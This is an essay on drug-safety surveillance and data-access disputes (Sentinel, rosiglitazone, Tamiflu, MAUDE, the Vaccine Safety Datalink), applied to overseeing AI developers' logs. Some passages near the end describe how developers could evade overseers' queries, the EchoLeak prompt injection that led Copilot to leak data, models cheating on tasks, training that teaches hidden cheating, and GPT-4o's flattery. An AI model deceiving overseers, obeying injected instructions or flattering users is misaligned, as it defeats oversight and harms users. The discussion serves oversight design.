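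By then the FDA had reached a similar conclusion about bleeding in the stomach and gut. FDA (2014) acknowledged that its Medicare study contradicted the earlier query, which had not allowed rigorous adjustment. It also suggested that age might explain the disagreement, since about a third of the dabigatran users in the query were 65 or younger. If the Medicare figure of 1.28 also applied to the Mini-Sentinel patients, confounding would have had to distort the first comparison by a factor of two to three. The later matched study, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, found no difference in bleeding outside the brain, so the question for younger patients is less clear.

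The first query was still useful. In the FDA's Medicare study, the rates for the two kinds of bleeding add up to about 37.5 cases per 1,000 person-years on dabigatran and 36.1 on warfarin, so the overall rates were close, as the FDA had said. Dabigatran users had more bleeding in the gut and much less in the brain, where it is more often fatal. They also had fewer strokes and deaths. A quick unadjusted count was enough to show that the surge in reports greatly exaggerated the danger, but it could not reliably detect an increase as small as the 28 per cent rise in gut bleeding.

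### Benfluorex: measuring a suspected harm

The French drug company Servier sold benfluorex as Mediator from 1976, officially for overweight people with diabetes, though many people took it just to lose weight. The body turns benfluorex into a substance it also makes from fenfluramine, a slimming drug that companies withdrew in 1997 because it damaged heart valves. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, noticed valve disease in patients who had taken benfluorex and pressed the authorities to investigate.

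France's national health insurance covers almost everyone and keeps prescription records that researchers can link to hospital stays, so French researchers, unlike those in the United States, did not need to combine answers from many insurers. In *Benfluorex and valvular heart disease* (2010), Weill and colleagues, several of whom worked for the insurer, studied 1,048,173 people aged 40 to 69 who had received diabetes drugs in 2006, including 43,044 who had taken benfluorex. The researchers counted hospital admissions for leaking heart valves in 2007 and 2008.

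People who had taken benfluorex were 3.1 times as likely to go into hospital with a leaking heart valve (95 per cent interval 2.4 to 4.0), after adjustment for differences between the groups. They were 3.9 times as likely to have surgery to replace a valve (2.6 to 6.1). People who had taken less of the drug had a lower risk, as one would expect if the drug was the cause.

Confounding is a less convincing objection here than with dabigatran. The result was 2.9 before adjustment and hardly changed after it. The insurance records did not include patients' weight, but obesity is not known to make valves leak three times as often. The admissions took place before the affair became public in late 2009, so publicity cannot explain the excess. The study probably missed many milder cases that never led to a hospital stay.

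French regulators already had early results from the insurance data when they suspended sales in November 2009. The drug had been on sale for 33 years. For the last few of those years, the insurer had held records that could have revealed the harm, but nobody had checked them for it. Such a database is of little use for safety until someone decides which drug and which harm to examine.

### What insurance records leave out

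The most common problem with Sentinel is missing detail. The FDA must find Sentinel insufficient before it can order a company to do a study. Between 2016 and 2021 it found the system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, according to slides from the Sentinel System (2024). Sentinel's operations centre counted another 134 such findings between 2022 and 2024, mostly about drugs the FDA had not yet approved.

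The following counts give the reasons for the later findings, excluding one group of pregnancy studies. Sixty concerns needed laboratory results or other clinical measurements that claims do not include. For 43, diagnosis codes could not identify the condition well enough, and for 25 the investigators needed doctors' notes. Another 25 needed longer follow-up, often because cancers take years to appear. Only three had too few patients.

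Even a good set of diagnosis codes may not be accurate enough. Investigators have a method for identifying progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, and about 90 per cent of the cases it flags are correct. The FDA still decided that it needed something more precise for patients with multiple sclerosis. Codes can also miss many cases. In the Stanford search for heart attacks on Vioxx, LePendu and colleagues found 339 matching patients in doctors' notes but only 16 in the diagnosis codes. They attribute the gap to hospitals coding what they treat, so a patient with arthritis who comes in with an ulcer may leave with a code for the ulcer alone.

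Sentinel has started to link claims to electronic health records for more than 20 million people. The linked data will help with laboratory results but include fewer patients for studies of rare harms. Linking is also expensive because each additional source needs agreements on privacy and access, and clinicians have to check new sets of codes against real records and revise them when coding practice changes.

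The system can be slow too. The FDA published its first count for dabigatran two years after approving the drug, and the adjusted Medicare study 18 months later. By the end of 2013, pharmacies had supplied the drug to about 934,000 patients. Bradley and colleagues used records up to February 2022, finished their analysis in August 2023 and published it in April 2026. Much of the delay before analysis comes from insurers, which need time to settle claims and convert them to the common format. In October 2025, the database's records for 2024 were probably still incomplete.

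### How much the FDA uses Sentinel

Sentinel has changed relatively few decisions directly. From 2016 to 2023 the FDA used it to evaluate 170 safety concerns, and safety warnings on labels changed for 12 of them, according to a poster from the Sentinel Initiative (2024). Of the 86 studies between 2022 and 2024, four contributed to label changes and one to a product's withdrawal. The 2015 outside assessment found that most safety reviewers knew little about the system, though a small group used it often.

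These counts understate Sentinel's value, because many studies find no reason to act. In 17 of the 86 studies, the FDA concluded, partly from Sentinel's results, that no action was needed. Records of use can also justify removing a rule. Since 2015 the FDA had required doctors to document regular blood tests for patients on clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can dangerously lower the number of white blood cells. An advisory committee received Sentinel data on how often patients had the tests and how often the harm occurred, and voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary. The FDA ended the requirement in June 2025.

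The FDA mostly uses Sentinel to test suspicions that arose elsewhere. For example, a published report described an infant who had severe low blood sugar after treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to check how many children took beta-blockers and how often they had severe low blood sugar, and then approved new warnings. The agency also uses Sentinel to search for unexpected harms by checking many diagnoses at once. By the end of 2024, these searches had produced two statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after an initial review. Active surveillance has therefore not replaced spontaneous reporting, even with more than a billion person-years of data.

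### Who holds the records

Abbott points out in *The Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* that the records in Sentinel belong mainly to insurers and health care providers. Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes dabigatran, could not change what an insurer had recorded about bleeding, and the insurer had no stake in defending the drug. The insurer might have preferred patients to use a cheaper drug, but it had also paid their hospital bills and had little reason to hide them. Several insurers answered the same query, so the operations centre could notice if one returned unusual figures.

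An AI system's developer or host usually holds the logs, so a regulator that copied Sentinel exactly would send its analysis program to the company under investigation and ask that company to report the result.

A distributed query would still have advantages. Developers could keep conversations on their own computers and return only totals, which would protect users' privacy and reveal few trade secrets. It would also look much less like the bulk demand for user records that a court blocked in New York. The method is technically plausible, since some developers already use automated tools to summarise their logs. AI logs exist almost as soon as people use a model, so the overseer would not have to wait for records the way drug regulators wait for insurance claims.

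Sentinel's design protects patients' privacy but does little to guard against a dishonest data holder, because it has not really needed to. Under the same design, an AI developer would read the overseer's program and know what was being counted. The developer could then leave out a product, run the program on incomplete logs, or shorten the time it keeps records before the next query. Honest mistakes would matter too. One engineer might count an agent that restarts after an error as one session while another counts it as two, which would change the denominator, and the overseer would have no other holder's figures for comparison.

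*Beyond Training* found a similar weakness in a wider set of tools. It examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use and judged that 15 rely on technology already operating commercially. But this assessment assumes that the company cooperates, and the paper also considers possible deceptions, such as lying about which model is running.

### Checking a developer's answer

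An overseer could start by checking total usage, the denominator in any rate of harm. Developers bill many customers by the amount of text a model processes, so total usage in the logs should roughly agree with invoices and with the computing time the company bought. A developer that hid a tenth of its paid usage would also have to falsify its accounts. Free use leaves no invoices, so this check is weaker for consumer chatbots.

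The overseer could use test sessions to check the count of harms. It would open ordinary accounts, produce sessions that the program should count, and let the developer run the query. After the developer had fixed its list of counted sessions, the overseer would identify the test sessions and check whether they were on the list. If the query missed a random 5 per cent of relevant sessions, 60 test sessions would reveal the gap about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954), consistent with the rule of three. The test would not work if the developer recognised the accounts or left out a product that the overseer had not tested.

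Overseers could also require the developer to submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs each day, a short code that changes if anyone alters the records. An inspector could later use it to confirm that the logs were the original ones. The fingerprint would not show that the logs were complete when the developer made it, so a right to inspect would remain important. An inspector could rerun the program on the company's premises, read a random sample of the sessions, and ask engineers how the logging works. The FDA has had a comparable right to inspect drug companies' records since 1962.

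### Records from hosts and business customers

Cloud companies could supply a second set of records. *Beyond Training* discusses a proposal to use these companies as record-keepers and verifiers for AI oversight. A host that is independent of the developer can confirm how much computing a model used and when, which helps estimate the total use needed to calculate rates of harm. But the host may know nothing about what the model did. The largest hosts have also invested in leading developers or build models themselves, so they are less neutral than an insurer.

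Business customers are more like Sentinel's insurers. A hospital that uses an AI scribe has the recordings, the notes and the patients' later treatment, so it can link use to harm. A software company knows whether an agent deleted its files. If a few dozen large customers kept such records in a common format, with the model version and the type of task, an overseer could send them all the same query and compare the answers. Customers would have their own reasons not to report harm, since a hospital that reports a harmful note may be admitting that nobody checked it. But a developer would find it harder to influence several customers with different interests than its own logging team.

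Confounding would affect these comparisons as well. If customers give a new model their hardest tasks, the new model may cause more failures than the old one even if it is safer. A developer, unlike an insurer, can address this by assigning similar sessions to two versions at random and comparing the results. Companies already use such experiments to test their products. An overseer with access to the results would have better evidence about the difference between two versions than Sentinel had about dabigatran and warfarin, if somebody recorded the harms.

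Customers' records would not cover people who use a chatbot at home. To link their conversations to later illnesses, an overseer would have to identify the same person in the developer's logs and in medical records. This would be much more intrusive than anything Sentinel requires of its partners.

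## Disputes over who may see drug-safety data

By 2004, drug regulators in the United States and Europe could demand detailed results from the trials of any medicine they approved, but doctors and outside researchers generally saw only what companies chose to publish. Most of the disputes that followed were about trial reports, which cover a limited number of patients over a fixed period, whereas AI logs are larger and more personal. The disputes still matter for AI because they tested the usual objections to disclosure and, in Europe, settled who has to show that disclosure would do harm.

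### Paroxetine, rosiglitazone and a public register

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil). The suit alleged "repeated and persistent fraud" and accused GSK of suppressing data from at least four trials in adolescents (Dyer, 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*). According to the suit, the unpublished results suggested that the drug worked no better than a placebo in young people and sometimes made suicidal thoughts more likely.

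GSK settled that August for $2.5 million. According to CBS News, the company said it had already released the data by other means and wanted to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit. Because GSK settled, no court decided whether a company must publish unfavourable results.

The settlement did require GSK to set up a public register. KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today* reports that GSK had to post summaries of every trial it conducted after 27 December 2000 and add new trials within ten months of completion. GSK could decide which older trials were medically significant enough to include. The first batch covered 65 trials of a different drug, the diabetes treatment rosiglitazone (Avandia). Thirty employees spent a month on it, or about two weeks of one person's time per trial.

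According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, asked GSK for records of individual patients rather than summaries. The company agreed only if a GSK statistician did the analysis, and Nissen refused. For *Effect of rosiglitazone on the risk of myocardial infarction and death*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) instead used published articles, the FDA's website and GSK's register.

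In a pooled analysis of 42 trials, the odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone as in the comparison groups. *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance* (Kazi, 2007) gives the 95 per cent interval as 1.03 to 1.98. The lower limit is barely above 1, and the trials recorded only 158 heart attacks. If doctors had classified a few of those cases differently, chance would have been a plausible explanation for the difference.

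GSK's own pooled analyses in 2005 and 2006 had already found similar increases in ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), of 29 and 31 per cent. One of the journal's reviewers, a GSK consultant, faxed Nissen's confidential draft to the company the day after Nissen submitted it. A GSK statistician then checked the draft and found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings", according to the Senate Finance Committee. GSK rejected the committee's conclusions, saying it had consistently shared its data with regulators and citing an independent analysis of 164 trials that found no association with heart attacks. If regulators did have the data all along, the register's main effect was to let someone else analyse the trials and publish the result.

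### What later evidence did to the result

The estimate for heart attacks fell as researchers added data:

| Analysis | Data | Heart attacks on rosiglitazone relative to comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First pooled analysis, 2007 | 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| The same with interim results from GSK's RECORD trial | 43 trials | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.75) |
| Final RECORD results, 2009 | One trial, 4,447 patients | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) |
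| Patient-level reanalysis, 2020 | 33 trials, 21,156 patients | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
| The same with summaries of other trials | Up to 103 more trials | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |

The second row comes from *Rosiglitazone*, which tested in 2009 how much the result depended on the statistical method. The RECORD figures come from *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. The last two rows come from *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020), which also found a clearer increase in heart failure, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09).

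Regulators disagreed about whether to keep the drug on sale. In September 2010 the European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending sales, because the accumulated data supported a higher cardiovascular risk and it could not identify any further restrictions that would reduce that risk. The FDA kept the drug on sale under tight restrictions. In 2013 it lifted most of them, saying that RECORD did "not confirm the signal" of 2007 (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). The FDA ended the last special measures in December 2015.

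The FDA changed its mind partly because of a recheck of RECORD by researchers at Duke University. Nissen objected in an interview with NEJM (2013) that GSK had supplied the files for the recheck while facing lawsuits over the drug. RECORD was also unblinded, so doctors and patients knew which treatment each patient was taking. Nissen's objection is reasonable, but the 2020 reanalysis did not depend on RECORD and still left the question of heart attacks open.

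Rosiglitazone is therefore a poor example of a company hiding proof that its drug was deadly. In 2007 FDA scientists estimated that it had caused about 83,000 extra heart attacks, but that figure assumes an increase in risk that the agency later said the data did not demonstrate. The register still produced a signal that deserved investigation. Spitzer's lawsuit was about an antidepressant, and the people drafting the settlement did not need to foresee that the register's first important use would involve a diabetes drug.

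### Tamiflu: summaries or full reports

GSK's register contained summaries, which leave a lot out. When a company applies to sell a drug, it gives regulators a clinical study report on each trial, often thousands of pages long, with the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables. Germany's health technology institute checked trial documents for 12 items that a reader needs to judge a trial, such as how investigators assigned patients to groups and which adverse events occurred. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of the items, register entries on 51 per cent and journal articles on 46 per cent.

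The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, wanted these reports because of oseltamivir, the influenza drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. Cochrane's 2006 review drew on an analysis of ten industry trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Governments were stockpiling the drug because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. The United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion on it before the 2009 pandemic.

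In 2009 the reviewers asked Roche for the data behind that analysis. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, printed the company's replies:

- October 2009: Roche declined because another group was starting a similar analysis.
- December 2009: The reviewers had refused to sign a contract that would have kept both the data and the contract itself secret. Roche publicly promised "full study reports" for the ten trials within days.
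- August 2010: Roche said it had supplied about 3,200 pages. It cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property, and questioned the reviewers' independence.
- January 2011: Roche said the reviewers had all the trial data they required.
- April 2011: Roche said that reviewing detailed information was the job of regulators.

Roche agreed in April 2013 to release the reports, and the reviewers received them later that year, about four years after their first request.

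Roche's last argument in 2011, that regulators already do this work, was true of the FDA, which had examined the trials carefully. It required the drug's label to state that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and rebuked Roche for claiming otherwise. But this did little good while other agencies were giving the opposite advice. The US health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) went on telling the public that the drug would prevent complications, and the European regulator agreed with them. Doshi and colleagues learned that the European regulator did not have full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

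In 2009 Cochrane said that its earlier evidence on complications "may be unreliable". By 2012 its reviewers had tens of thousands of pages from the European regulator and concluded that the evidence did not support the claims made for the drug. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues then reviewed the full study reports in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014). They found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and caused nausea and vomiting, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

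*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* criticizes the Cochrane analysis for counting everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have influenza. A later Roche-funded analysis found a benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed infection, whose symptoms were about a day shorter. That group may matter more to a doctor who can test for influenza, but a government handing out tablets in an epidemic may care more about everyone with a fever.

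Other researchers can now study such questions without asking Roche. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a 2023 analysis, used the company's reports from an open database run by the *BMJ* and found no clear reduction in hospital admissions, even among patients with confirmed influenza.

The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes billions of euros as wasted. That seems too strong, because a government facing an unfamiliar virus might sensibly buy a drug that only possibly helps, and much of the buying came before Cochrane's request. But with earlier access to the data, governments would at least have known how weak the evidence was.

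### The European Medicines Agency changes its policy

Anyone in the European Union can ask to see documents that an EU body holds, without giving a reason. Under Regulation 1049/2001, the body must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) long relied on this exception to withhold study reports.

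Two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre challenged the practice in 2007, when the agency refused to give them reports on two slimming drugs. They complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration in EU bodies. The Ombudsman found that the agency had not justified its refusal, and in 2010 the agency agreed to release the reports. That November it announced that it would release study reports on request once it had decided whether to approve a drug.

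A second policy, in October 2014, went further by committing the agency to publish clinical reports on its own initiative, starting with applications submitted from January 2015. The first reports appeared in October 2016. The agency largely stopped publishing in 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and did not restart until September 2023. It stopped because it lacked the staff, not because anyone had won a legal argument against publication. A public right to see AI incident files could lapse in the same way.

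### AbbVie and InterMune

Two American companies sued in 2013 to stop the first policy. AbbVie's case concerned reports on its bestselling arthritis drug, adalimumab (Humira), and InterMune's concerned reports on pirfenidone, a lung drug. AbbVie had reason to worry about competitors, since one of the requests for its reports came from UCB, which sells a rival drug.

In April 2013 the president of the EU's General Court blocked release until the court could decide the cases. In November the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set those orders aside and sent them back for a closer look at the harm release would do. AbbVie withdrew its case in 2014 after the agency accepted a redacted version of the reports. The Ombudsman later criticised some of the redactions. InterMune's case also ended without a judgment.

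For several years, therefore, the agency released reports without knowing whether the courts would support it. Companies had an incentive to bargain over each document, and someone who wanted an unredacted report could not tell whether a missing passage was sensitive or had been removed only as part of a settlement.

### Who must prove harm

The Court of Justice answered the main question in two cases on 22 January 2020. PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep secret a study report on Translarna, its treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health wanted the same for toxicology studies of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

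Both companies argued for a general presumption of confidentiality. EU courts allow this presumption for some kinds of file, including those from merger investigations. An institution can then refuse a request without examining each document, and the person asking has to show why the presumption should not apply. If trial reports had this protection, a researcher would have to argue for releasing reports that only the company and the agency had read.

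Advocate General Gerard Hogan, one of the court's advisers, had recommended a general presumption. The judges disagreed, holding that an institution may sometimes rely on one but has no duty to do so, and that the agency was entitled to examine the reports passage by passage.

Before releasing a report, the agency consults the company, which must identify the passages it wants to protect and explain how releasing them would harm it. The harm must be specific and reasonably foreseeable, so a general statement that competitors might learn something is not enough. The agency then decides and removes the passages for which the company has made its case. If the company still objects, it can go to court, but the judges will look at what it told the agency at the time. The person requesting the report has to make a case only when arguing that the public interest outweighs a harm the company has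 shown.

PTC lost largely because it claimed the whole report was confidential and said too little about particular passages. The agency had already removed some details on its own initiative but left most of the report readable. It had removed batch numbers, dates that might identify patients, a description of how the company measured drug concentrations, and references to discussions with the FDA about the trial's design.

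Monsanto's pesticide case depended on what a company could expect when it handed over its data. The European judges asked what would happen if others read the data. That is a better question for a new industry, because an AI developer could not answer it by pointing to years of secrecy. The developer would have to say which field in an incident file would help a competitor, and how.

American public-records law has moved in the other direction. A company that wanted an agency to withhold its commercial information once had to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court removed that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a dispute over food-stamp sales. It is now generally enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. US lawmakers who want the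 European burden of proof for AI records would have to write it into the statute.

### Competitors, patients and poor reanalysis

Companies' fear that disclosure will help competitors is partly justified. A study report can show a rival which trial designs a regulator accepted and which measurements failed. EU law limits this advantage by barring makers of generic drugs from relying on the original company's data for eight years, even if they have read them. PTC argued that rivals could still use its report in countries without such a rule. This was possible, but PTC had to show that it was likely and did not.

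Few passages seem to need this protection. Doshi and colleagues found nothing commercially sensitive in the lightly redacted Tamiflu reports. The agency reports that in the first year of its 2014 policy it accepted 24 per cent of the commercial redactions companies proposed, and that these affected about 0.01 per cent of 1.3 million pages. But the agency was defending its policy, and companies wrote their later reports knowing that the public might read them. AI logs would also be harder to release than trial reports, because rivals could train their own models on them (distillation).

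Patient privacy is a more serious objection, because patients in rare-disease trials could be identified, as could people behind small counts in insurance data. The agency's guidance suggests keeping the chance of identifying any patient below 0.09, or about 1 in 11. A company can do this by showing only details that each patient shares with at least ten others, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges.

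This protection can remove information that safety researchers need. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021) report in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* that a 2020 reanalysis of rosiglitazone that they helped write undercounted deaths in four trials. For the largest trial, they think GSK probably gave them an incomplete file of deaths, which can happen when a company anonymises data. In its study report for the same trial, GSK listed 96 deaths but hid all the causes. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the causes, which is a good reason to give it fuller access than the public.

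The same episode supports the industry's third objection, that outsiders will analyse the data badly. These were experienced researchers with no obvious reason to get it wrong, yet they miscounted deaths, the least ambiguous outcome, in files that recorded them under different labels, such as "fatal" events or "fatal outcomes". Hostile or careless analysts would make worse mistakes, which might lead a frightened patient to stop taking a useful drug.

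But secrecy would not have prevented the error, and a critic could spot it only because the researchers had published their counts. The terms of access made it harder to correct. The researchers could use the data only on a secure server, for a fixed period. By the time the critic questioned their figures, their access had ended and GSK had moved its data to another platform, so they could not rerun the analysis, though their main conclusions survived. Wallach and colleagues suggest keeping the files and code available for about five years after publication.

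Patient records also corrected mistakes in the company's summaries. The records listed more heart attacks than the summaries did in 26 of 29 trials that earlier analyses had covered. An overseer who receives only totals from an AI developer should expect some similar discrepancies, even if nobody is trying to mislead.

Companies also fear that opponents will search a large dataset until something looks bad. The remedy is to make analysts publish their plan first. Roche asked for this in 2010, and the Cochrane reviewers agreed it was reasonable and sent their protocol that December. Sending it did not get them the remaining reports, which suggests that poor analysis was not Roche's only concern.

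### Device reports that the FDA kept to itself

In the next dispute, the regulator had the data and kept them from the public. Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which puts the reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. From the late 1990s, the agency let some manufacturers instead send periodic spreadsheets of problems it already knew about. These spreadsheets, called alternative summary reports, did not appear in MAUDE.

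The arrangement was meant to spare reviewers from reading thousands of separate reports of the same familiar device failure, which would take up their time and may cause them to miss new problems. But doctors and researchers searched MAUDE without realising how much was missing. In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the hidden channel, so anyone searching MAUDE would have seen less than 1 per cent of that year's stapler reports.

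The FDA ended the programme that year and released about 5.7 million old reports. In 2021 it also moved surgical staplers for internal use into a category with stricter requirements. The counts can't be used to judge how dangerous staplers were, because they don't include how often staplers were used and many malfunctions hurt nobody. But they are evidence that a public database can badly mislead users who don't know what the agency has left out.

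The FDA fixed this without giving up summary reports. A newer programme still lets manufacturers combine reports of similar malfunctions, but the summaries appear in MAUDE. AI regulators will probably want something similar, since a single fault in a popular model could produce thousands of nearly identical incidents. Regulators could group these incidents and publish the number in each group, which would reveal very little about a developer's business.

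The stapler reports stayed out of public view without any company having to prove commercial harm. The FDA had designed the exemption for convenience, and few outsiders knew about it, so nobody challenged it for about twenty years. Regulator access alone would not have exposed the problem, because the FDA already had every report.

### The Vaccine Safety Datalink

The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) is an American system that links vaccination records to later illnesses. The CDC has run it with health care organisations since 1990. Like the insurers in Sentinel, these organisations now keep their own records and answer the CDC's queries.

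Around 2000, CDC researchers used the system to study thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative. Some early analyses suggested links with developmental problems, but the study published in 2003 found no consistent association. Vaccine critics accused the agency of adjusting the analysis until the links disappeared. The agency could not easily refute the accusation while no one else could check the data.

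Under pressure from Congress, the CDC had begun in 2002 to let outside researchers analyse older VSD data at a secure centre in Maryland. The researchers needed approval for a specific study and could not take patients' records away. Two of them were Mark Geier, a doctor, and his son David, who both believed that vaccines cause autism. Officials cut their work short, saying that the Geiers had attempted unapproved analyses and tried to merge files in a way that endangered patients' confidentiality.

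The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, examined the arrangement in *Vaccine Safety Research, Data Access, and Public Trust* (2005). It supported outside access but wanted more independence and openness in how the CDC ran it. It recommended that people outside the agency help review research plans and requests for data, and that the agency take care when releasing preliminary findings, which the public can easily mistake for settled ones. The recommendations were meant to prevent outsiders from handling the data carelessly and to protect the public by ensuring that the agency did not check its work alone.

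In 2025 the concern shifted to the government's own use of the data. In March, *The Washington Post* reported that the US health department had hired David Geier to look for a link between vaccines and autism. Large studies in several countries have found no such link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, later told senators that Geier was a contractor who would examine whether information had disappeared from the VSD. Scientists and some senators objected to giving Geier access again after officials had stopped him for breaking the rules. Maryland's medical board had also disciplined him for practising medicine without a licence.

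Somebody should be able to check whether an agency has deleted inconvenient data, which is Kennedy's stated purpose, and the critics of 2003 had been asking for much the same thing. But the check needs an analyst who has no stake in the answer and follows a plan that others have seen. The rules for outside researchers required an approved plan and limited what they could take away. A department that controls the programme can choose its own analyst and relax such conditions.

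The distributed design provides some protection, because an official who wants to run an improper query needs the cooperation of several health care organisations. These organisations hold the records, have their own duties to patients, and can refuse a query that their agreements do not cover. But they could also use this power to obstruct an honest investigation, and small organisations that depend on federal money may not feel free to refuse.

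Only one company may be in a position to refuse a request for AI logs, and the logs reveal more about people than drug-safety data does. People tell chatbots about their politics, health and legal troubles, so an official who can search the logs could look for critics of the government as easily as for dangerous medical advice. A law that gives an overseer access to such logs would need to limit searches to stated safety purposes and require a record of every query, which a court or an independent inspector could examine.

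## What AI developers record, keep and show to outsiders

When people use a model on its developer's servers, the developer can record nearly everything that users type and that the model produces. These records can be much more detailed than an insurer's records of a course of treatment. The developer then deletes much of this data to follow its deletion schedules and customer contracts, and outsiders see the rest only on terms the developer accepts.

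### What a developer can log

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a cheap flight, and it buys a ticket for the wrong day. The developer may have all of these records of the session:

| Record | In this example | What it could help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Account data and metadata | Who asked, when, and which version of the model answered | Whether the same version failed other people |
| System prompt, the standing instructions the model receives | An instruction to confirm before paying | Whether the instructions were at fault |
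| User's prompt | The request and the dates | Whether the request was ambiguous |
| Outside information | The web pages the agent read | Whether a page was wrong or contained hidden instructions |
| Tool calls | The search, the payment and the airline's replies | What the agent actually did |
| Model reasoning | The text the model wrote while working on the task | Why it chose that flight |
| Output | The message telling the user about the booking | Whether the agent described its actions accurately |
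| Classifier flags | An automatic warning that something looked wrong | Whether the company had a chance to step in |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers log every component of an agent, because the model is only one of them. Ordinary software carries messages between the model and its tools. If an airline's website returned an error and that software failed to pass it on to the model, the model's log would look normal.

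System prompts can matter just as much. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. An investigator with only the users' chats could not have identified that cause, even though the fault was visible in them.

The model's reasoning, or chain of thought, is probably the most useful of these records and the easiest to trust too much. Some OpenAI models wrote about cheating on a task before they did it. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating.

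### What investigators need besides logs

Investigators often cannot tell from session logs why a model behaves as it does. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering in April 2025, even OpenAI did not find the cause obvious. It suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Ezell and colleagues therefore want investigators to have system documentation as well, including a log of what changed in each version. After a severe incident, investigators might also need to run the same version of the model under the same conditions, perhaps on the company's premises.

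They also need information about the agent's tools, such as what a tool let the agent do, how the agent got access to it, and what was in a shopping cart before and after the agent used the tool. Some of this exists only on the user's computer, so the developer would have to ask the user for it.

EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can establish without these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Public notices describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or had distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway. These faults may need different repairs, so outsiders could not judge whether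 Microsoft's fix was adequate.

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs, the exact model version and basic facts about the tools. The developer would keep the complete records and give them to investigators on request.

### How the records disappear

Outsiders cannot get logs that a company has already deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policy. That August, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if the consumers let it train models on those chats.

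Under these rules, the company keeps a conversation longest if the user agreed to training or its software detected a problem. An overseer looking for unexpected harms would want the conversations that are deleted soonest, those in which the user refused training and the software missed the harm. Thirty days is also short compared with the time people take to report harm. The French patients who reported drug reactions took about eight months on average, and if AI users were as slow, many of the relevant logs would be deleted long before they reported.

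OpenAI and Anthropic also offer zero-retention contracts to approved business customers, under which the developers do not store prompts and outputs unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that developers be strict about who qualifies, so that fewer people can misuse a model without leaving a record.

When a customer runs a model on its own servers, the customer may hold the only logs and decides how long to keep them.

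Ezell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers would store complete logs for a fixed initial period and extend it if an incident needed investigation. Developers would also keep logs for longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Longer retention can prevent users from having their chats deleted, as a dispute over ChatGPT showed in 2025. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The order covered the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT and most businesses that built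 products on OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities), or customers with zero-retention contracts.

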